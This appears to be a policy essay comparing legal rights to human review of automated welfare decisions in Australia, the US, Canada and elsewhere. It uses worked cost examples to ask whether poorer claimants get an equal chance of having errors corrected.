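The royal commission on Robodebt called for changes to the law on automated decisions, and in November 2024 Australia's Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework for their use by government. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026), Terry Carney, an emeritus law professor at the University of Sydney, tests the reforms by imagining a new scheme with all of Robodebt's features except its illegality. This is a hard test because a court case about Robodebt's legality finally stopped the scheme.

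A claimant's first problem would be finding out about the scheme. From December 10, 2026, organisations must disclose in their privacy policies if they use software for decisions that could significantly affect people. They do not have to explain how it works, and the government has kept the rule that exempts cabinet documents from freedom of information requests. A claimant could therefore learn that software was involved but not that it averaged incomes.

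A claimant who suspects a mistake can appeal to the Administrative Review Tribunal. It is free and informal for welfare cases, and its members reconsider the whole decision. But claimants must first seek an internal review, which has a target of 49 days and often takes longer. Hardly any of the wrong Robodebt decisions reached a tribunal.

Reforms have made it harder for the government to avoid the tribunal. Under Robodebt, officials sometimes delayed the formal decision that people needed before they could appeal. The 2024 consultation paper recognised that the legal definition of a decision might be too narrow. Carney would widen it, but not to include software that chooses whom to investigate for fraud, though he would have regulators check such software for bias. He thinks it does no more harm than an investigator making the same choice, but this underrates the effect of scale, since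 software can select far more people.

The tribunal's leaders can now also refer a recurring problem to the government, which has three months to report what it has done. This could help people who never appeal. But the government may not fix the problem, and the tribunal may not notice it if hardly anyone appeals. Carney concludes that the reforms protect individuals better than before but do too little about errors that affect thousands of people at once.

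### Different rules for each American programme

The strongest American rules apply to particular programmes. In SNAP, state employees hired through a merit system must conduct the interview and decide whether the applicant qualifies. Applicants don't have to ask for this, but Missouri's phone lines show that they may not be able to reach the staff. The rule also doesn't stop staff from relying on whatever the software calculates.

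SNAP recipients can challenge a cut at a hearing, and if they request one soon enough, their benefits usually continue until the decision. This protection reflects the same concern as *Goldberg v. Kelly*, but people who lose may have to repay what they received in the meantime.

White House memo M-25-21, issued in April 2025, covers federal agencies' own use of AI. If AI is a main basis for a decision about something like access to benefits, the agency must test it, train the people who oversee it, and offer timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". Agency officials can waive these requirements. The memo doesn't cover states, which run SNAP and Medicaid, so it excludes much of the software that poor Americans encounter.

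In December 2024, New York's governor signed a law that required continuing human review when state agencies used automated systems to decide on public assistance. Amendments in early 2025 shifted the law's focus to hiring software and an inventory of the state's AI systems, leaving benefit claimants with much less protection.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government requires human involvement based on how much damage a decision could do. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department fills in a questionnaire that places each system at one of four levels, and publishes the result. At levels I and II, where the effects are brief or probably reversible, the decision may be fully automated. At levels III and IV, where the effects are lasting or hard to reverse, a person must make the final decision, even if the people affected don't request it.

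Much depends on how departments judge what is reversible. An agency can repay a benefit it wrongly stopped for two months, but it can't undo an eviction in the meantime. A mistake that is reversible for someone with savings may therefore be permanent for someone without them. The directive doesn't cover provincial governments, which run most of Canada's social assistance.

### Rights that depend on asking

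Most of these rules leave it to the claimant to start a review:

| Rule | Who starts the human review | Main difficulty for a poor claimant |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Claimant | National law sets the safeguards for most benefits |
| EU AI Act | Nobody, since it provides oversight and explanations | Most duties start in December 2027 |
| UK's 2025 Act | Claimant | Proving that a person's involvement was not meaningful |
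| New Zealand's Standard | Claimant | Payments may stop during the review |
| Australia's tribunal | Claimant, after an internal review | Two stages, and little information about the software |
| SNAP's staffing rule | Agency | Getting through to the staff |
| US federal memo | Usually the claimant | State-run programmes are not covered |
| Canada's levels III and IV | Agency | Provincial benefits are not covered |

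The state laws that require a clinician to review insurance refusals also work without a request, but they mostly protect people with private insurance.

These rights are legally the same for people at every income level, and several are free to use. But none of the rules in the table appears to require an agency to record how often people at different income levels ask for a review or succeed in one. New Zealand's ministry must monitor its systems for discrimination, and Canadian departments must test theirs for bias, but both duties cover the automated decisions, not who gets them corrected. The American figures on which income groups respond to tax audits came from the Taxpayer Advocate's own research. Without similar figures for benefits, an agency could obey all of these rules and not notice if its poorest claimants hardly used their rights.

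## What an equal right to human review would have to contain

When people have to ask for a review, most errors can go uncorrected. Suppose a benefits agency makes 100,000 adverse decisions in a year, and 10,000 of them are wrong. If 15% of the people affected by those errors appeal and 80% of those win, the agency corrects 1,200 errors and leaves 8,800 in place.

Now suppose that staff spend 20 minutes on each of the agency's 100,000 cases a year before the decision takes effect, and correct 5,000 of the 10,000 errors. The work takes about 33,000 hours a year, which requires 21 full-time staff at 1,600 hours each. At two hours a case, the agency would need 125 staff.

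### Reviewing every case first

The 20-minute check is a lighter version of the hearing that the US Supreme Court required in *Goldberg v. Kelly*. The check happens before anyone loses money, and nobody has to request it.

Green raises the best objection, that reviewers may notice very little. In the example, the early check corrects more errors than appeals do only if reviewers catch more than 12% of the errors. Reviewers also reverse some correct decisions. If they reversed 2% of the 90,000 correct decisions, 1,800 people would receive money they did not qualify for.

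Longer reviews soon yield fewer corrections per hour of work. Even if two-hour reviews caught 90% of errors, each of the extra 4,000 corrections would take about 42 hours, compared with less than seven for each of the first 5,000. With 33 staff, an agency could instead give every case 20 minutes and reserve two-hour reviews for the tenth of cases that look most doubtful.

Agencies often buy software to save this kind of work. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, a brief on public benefits from the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, warn that the cost of proper oversight will probably offset the savings an agency hopes for. They want agencies to count that cost before adopting a system. They also accept that research has not yet shown which kind of oversight works best for benefits, so the 50% catch rate in the example is a guess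 that an agency would have to test.

### Software that can approve but not refuse

An agency can more easily have staff check every refusal if software handles the approvals. In *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), MACPAC, a commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, recommends this division of work for decisions about whether care is medically necessary. It wants the federal government to tell states and insurers that software alone may not refuse or reduce care. Someone with suitable expertise would have to review each proposed refusal and judge the individual patient's need.

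Federal rules already require an expert to make these refusals in Medicaid managed care, but do not mention automation. MACPAC would clarify those rules and extend the requirement to the Medicaid programmes that states run themselves. Some states and insurers already let software approve requests without a person, and those that MACPAC interviewed said their software never refuses a request. Patients benefit from the speed, as software vendors have reported median approval times as short as 29 seconds.

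A human reviewer can still approve the software's refusals without reading them, as Cigna's doctors allegedly did in batches of 50. MACPAC's demand for an individual judgement would forbid this, but to enforce it, a regulator would need to know how the reviewers work. MACPAC found that states and the federal government know little about how insurers use automation, so it also recommends that states make insurers disclose their automated tools and how they test and oversee them.

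Nowak proposes a similar rule for humanitarian aid, under which software "may build a queue for human review" but may not reject anyone. Nowak's system ranks households and leaves the decision to staff. So far, Nowak has trained and validated it only on an artificial population. Nowak does not treat human oversight as a guarantee either.

If a programme ranks households and its money runs out after the first 500, the next household gets nothing, although nobody decided to refuse it. Nowak cites a programme in Togo that used phone data to rank households and missed 53% of the rural households it was meant to reach. For the rule to protect people when funds are limited, a place below the cut-off has to count as an adverse decision that a person reviews.

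### Payment during the review

A review that takes two months does little for a family that can't pay this month's rent. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban would go further than SNAP's continued benefits. They say an agency should consider presuming that people qualify when it cannot oversee its software in time and decisions are late.

Continuing payments until the review is done can cost more than the reviewers do. Suppose all 100,000 decisions in the example would stop an existing payment of $50 a week. Each week of waiting then costs $5 million, of which $4.5 million goes to people who do not qualify. If an hour of staff time costs $50, the 20-minute reviews cost about $1.7 million in total.

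The main objection to continuing payments during a review is the expense, and reclaiming the money afterwards could leave poor people in debt. But the expense also gives the agency a reason to hire enough reviewers. If payments stop during the review, a backlog saves the agency money, and backlogs can build up easily, as New Zealand's experience in 2026 shows. An agency that has to keep paying might rush its reviews, so this protection works only alongside rules on how carefully staff examine a case.

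### A reviewer with a name, time and authority

The US Taxpayer Advocate wanted each letter audit assigned to a single examiner, but only once the taxpayer made contact. This would cost less than assigning an examiner to every case, because many people never respond. A small team could cover the examiner's absences, which would address the IRS's objection about delays, as long as one person remained responsible for the outcome.

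People also need to know what that person can do. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want agencies to state who is responsible for each decision and how far staff may change it. An official assessing home care, for example, might be allowed to replace the software's figure, or only to adjust it within a set margin. Their brief points out that even hearing officers often defer to software, sometimes because it has replaced every other standard they could apply. Giving these officers the power to overturn a decision achieves little unless the rules also specify what they should consider.

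Lévesque cites a California privacy law that forbids businesses to retaliate against consumers who opt out of data tracking. A similar rule could stop agencies from penalizing people who ask for human review by putting them in a slower queue.

The brief recommends that staff numbers rise with the number of automated decisions and that managers avoid rewarding speed, but it does not set a minimum time for each case. A fixed minimum would be easy to check but would waste time on simple cases, and a reviewer could leave a file open until the time was up. A limit on each reviewer's daily caseload would let reviewers spend more time on the cases that need it. Reviewers should also see what the claimant originally submitted, since the software's interpretation may omit the fact that matters.

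### Help for people who appeal

Funding representation would help people who struggle with formal hearings, and the Taxpayer Advocate's figures suggest, with some uncertainty, that it improves results.

Representation takes a lot of time if the agency does nothing else. Suppose 15% of all 100,000 people in the example appeal, including those whom the agency correctly refused. Giving each of them five hours of help would take 75,000 hours, more than twice as long as checking every case for 20 minutes. Representation therefore makes more sense after an early check, when fewer wrong decisions are left and the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

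It also reaches only people who appeal, a problem that isn't limited to the poor. *2024 ERISA claims and appeals procedures* (2025), an advisory council's report on American employer benefit plans, cites evidence that few people appeal refused health claims and that the requirements may be too complex or poorly understood.

### Access to the evidence

A representative can do little without evidence. Stewart proposes that people be able to test the system that decided their case. They would have 30 days after a decision against them to ask for access, and could then submit up to 50 altered versions of their own details to see whether the result changed. They would see the new scores but not the software's code.

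In Stewart's invented example, Maria, a 58-year-old job applicant, scores 0.42 when the pass mark is 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. She can use this result in an appeal, and the employer has to justify the difference.

Stewart's four grounds for an appeal all depend on a score changing when it should not. Some of the worst benefit systems gave results that stayed the same when they should have changed. Michigan's wage averaging, for example, gave the same result whichever weeks someone had worked. The grounds would also need to cover systems that ignore something important. People would also need to be able to check the facts on file, since a parent could not have learned from testing the system that HMRC's travel record was wrong.

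Stewart expects the testing system to cost a single-digit percentage of the cost of deploying the software. Stewart bases this estimate on the cost of credit-report disputes ($5–10 each) and data requests under the GDPR (€15–50 each), both of which may be simpler to handle than a benefits case.

People could use the tests to learn how to cheat, so Stewart would limit the number of tests to 50 and, for fraud detection, allow access only through licensed representatives. This is a reasonable precaution, but people accused of welfare fraud would again depend on finding a professional.

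Access to evidence is already unequal. Among the finished cases in Stewart's study, government agencies obtained evidence in all 34 of their cases, while people with a private lawyer or no lawyer obtained it in 23 of 32. Stewart proposes funding public testing services, running a standard set of tests for anyone who asks, and training staff in places such as libraries to help. Stewart concedes that better-equipped people would still have an advantage.

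### The right to be an exception

These tests show how a system treats a case, but an agency also needs a standard for deciding when its usual rule should not apply. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, propose the standard that Lévesque supports. A rule learned from data can be accurate on average and still be wrong for some people, and nobody can reliably tell in advance who they are. The decision-maker should therefore not assume that the rule fits the person. The more harm a decision could do, the more care the decision-maker must take to make sure the person is not an exception.

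Before using the rule, the decision-maker would have to:

1. assess how much harm each possible decision could do
2. justify the rule by how much relevant information about the person it uses, which Cen and Raghavan call individualisation
3. show that the decision takes proper account of the remaining uncertainty.

An agency can reduce uncertainty by looking up missing facts, but some will remain because nobody can predict certain events, such as whether someone will find a job next month. Extra detail can even make a prediction worse, because the software has fewer past cases that closely match the person. In Cen and Raghavan's extreme example, no amount of data available at birth could justify locking up a newborn because a model predicts that the child will one day commit murder.

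Many benefit errors involve facts that an agency can look up, as HMRC could have done in the Child Benefit cases. Such errors do the most harm to families with no savings, so a right that demands more care when more is at stake would often give poorer people a more careful review. However, Cen and Raghavan leave the question of how to measure harm to other work, and an agency that counted only the sum of money would miss that the same loss does more harm to a family without savings.

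A challenge to a decision would have three stages, modelled on American employment discrimination law. The person affected would first show that the decision-maker had failed in one of the three duties. The decision-maker could reply that doing better would have required significant resources or caused disproportionate harm to others. The person could then answer with a workable alternative.

A person could show that the right had been violated without proving that the decision was wrong. A judge who sentenced people by tossing a coin would violate the right even when the result happened to be correct. People could not claim to be exceptions just because they disliked a decision, and a careful decision-maker could make a mistake without violating the right.

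The proposal's weakest point is that it allows limited resources as a defence. A poorly funded benefits agency could use that defence more convincingly than a profitable bank, so the right might be weakest at the agencies with the fewest reviewers. Cen and Raghavan also wrote the proposal for rules learned from data, so it might not cover a fixed formula like Robodebt's income averaging.

### Publishing whose errors get corrected

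Poorer people could have all these rights on paper and still rarely benefit from them. Lévesque wants organisations to report what share of people they exempt from automation, who those people are and how the exemptions work. She also wants them to publish separate error rates for people and software. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want agencies to record when, why and for whom staff change a decision, and to publish how their systems perform for different groups.

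An agency could break these figures down by income, showing how many people in each group reached a reviewer, how long the review took and how often it changed the decision. The figures would not show how many errors went uncorrected, so the agency would also need to re-examine a random sample of adverse decisions, including those nobody appealed.

This is cheap compared with the other proposals. If about 10% of decisions are wrong, a sample of roughly 860 decisions would be enough to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points. At two hours a case, reviewing the sample for each income group would take one full-time employee about a year.

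Finding a comparison group is the harder problem. Nearly everyone in a programme for people on low incomes is poor, so its figures would have to be compared with those of another agency, such as the tax authority, whose cases may differ in difficulty. Some agencies would also have to collect income data they do not otherwise need.

### The same procedure, minutes or chance

Suppose the people wronged in the example belong to two groups, and 15% of the first group appeal, compared with 45% of the second. Both groups have the same right and the same 80% chance of winning an appeal, but the agency corrects 12% of the errors made against the first group and 36% of those made against the second.

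The 20-minute check narrows this gap but does not close it. Reviewers catch half of each group's errors, and people can still appeal the rest. If they appeal and win at the same rates as before, the agency corrects 56% of the first group's errors and 68% of the second's.

"Equal" review could therefore mean at least three things:

| Meaning | Result in the example | Proposals that serve it most directly |
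|---|---|---|
| The same procedure | 12% and 36% of errors corrected | Rights to appeal, see evidence and be an exception |
| The same minutes | 56% and 68%, including later appeals | Review of every case, minimum time |
| The same chance of correction | Equal by definition | Funded help, a reachable reviewer, published results |

A right to the same procedure is the easiest to write into law, but it does the least for people who don't appeal. A right to the same amount of reviewer time would help them, but hours are a poor measure of protection, since many of an IRS examiner's extra hours go into scrutinizing the taxpayer. A right to the same chance of correction comes closest to what people need from review. If no more of the first group appealed, reviewers would have to catch about 64% of its errors, instead of 50%, to give it a 68% chance of correction. That would probably take more time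 per case, so an equal chance of correction may require giving some groups more reviewer time than others.

A system that makes more mistakes about poor people would still harm them more, even if everyone had an equal chance of correction. If an agency gets 10% of one group's cases wrong and 5% of another's, and corrects 60% of the errors in both, wrong decisions remain in 4% of the first group's cases and 2% of the second's.

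Huq would probably start from that gap. Reviewing every case answers his complaint about who appeals, but not his doubts about whether reviewers are consistent. He would probably prefer to spend the 21 salaries on better data. If better data prevented half the errors, it would help as many people as the early check without making anyone wait. The random sample would suit him because it resembles the audits he proposes.

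Lévesque says the most direct way to end analog privilege is to make human treatment available to everyone. She thinks Meta was right to extend extra review to all its users, but doubts that it could offer everyone a meaningful version. She would therefore favour the same procedure for all, with any exemptions published to show whether powerful people were still getting something better. The early check would help with errors, but not with the intrusive data collection she also objects to.

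In Green's view, none of the three meanings matters much until an agency has shown that its reviewers catch errors. He proposes that agencies justify and test a system before using it, which would replace the example's assumed 50% catch rate with a measured one. If reviewers actually caught only 5% of errors, the same number of minutes would give both groups almost no protection.

### Ending special treatment

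An agency could also make the groups equal by giving the second group less. If it made appeals so difficult that only 15% of the second group used them, it would correct 12% of the errors in both groups. The first group would gain nothing, and more people would be left with wrong decisions.

Lévesque considers expanding the data behind child protection risk scores to include records from private therapists and luxury rehabilitation clinics. Rich and poor parents would be under the same surveillance, and the software might detect danger that it now misses in richer homes. But she urges great caution, because watching more families does not make the system fairer to families already under surveillance. She is more comfortable with banning harmful systems, which would end the privilege of escaping them because no one would be subject to them.

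The better argument for levelling down is political. If senior officials and executives had to use the same telephone lines and appeal forms as everyone else, they might get them fixed. Lévesque's account of why powerful people don't complain about bad technology makes this plausible, but there is no direct evidence that removing their exemptions improves a system for others.

An agency can often afford to improve review for poorer people without taking it away from richer ones. A 20-minute review for each of the 23,794 claimants whose Child Benefit HMRC suspended in 2025 would have taken about 7,900 hours, or a year's work for five full-time staff. HMRC had about 100 managers for its wealthy taxpayers. The reviewers would still have needed the payroll records, and some cases would have taken longer than 20 minutes.
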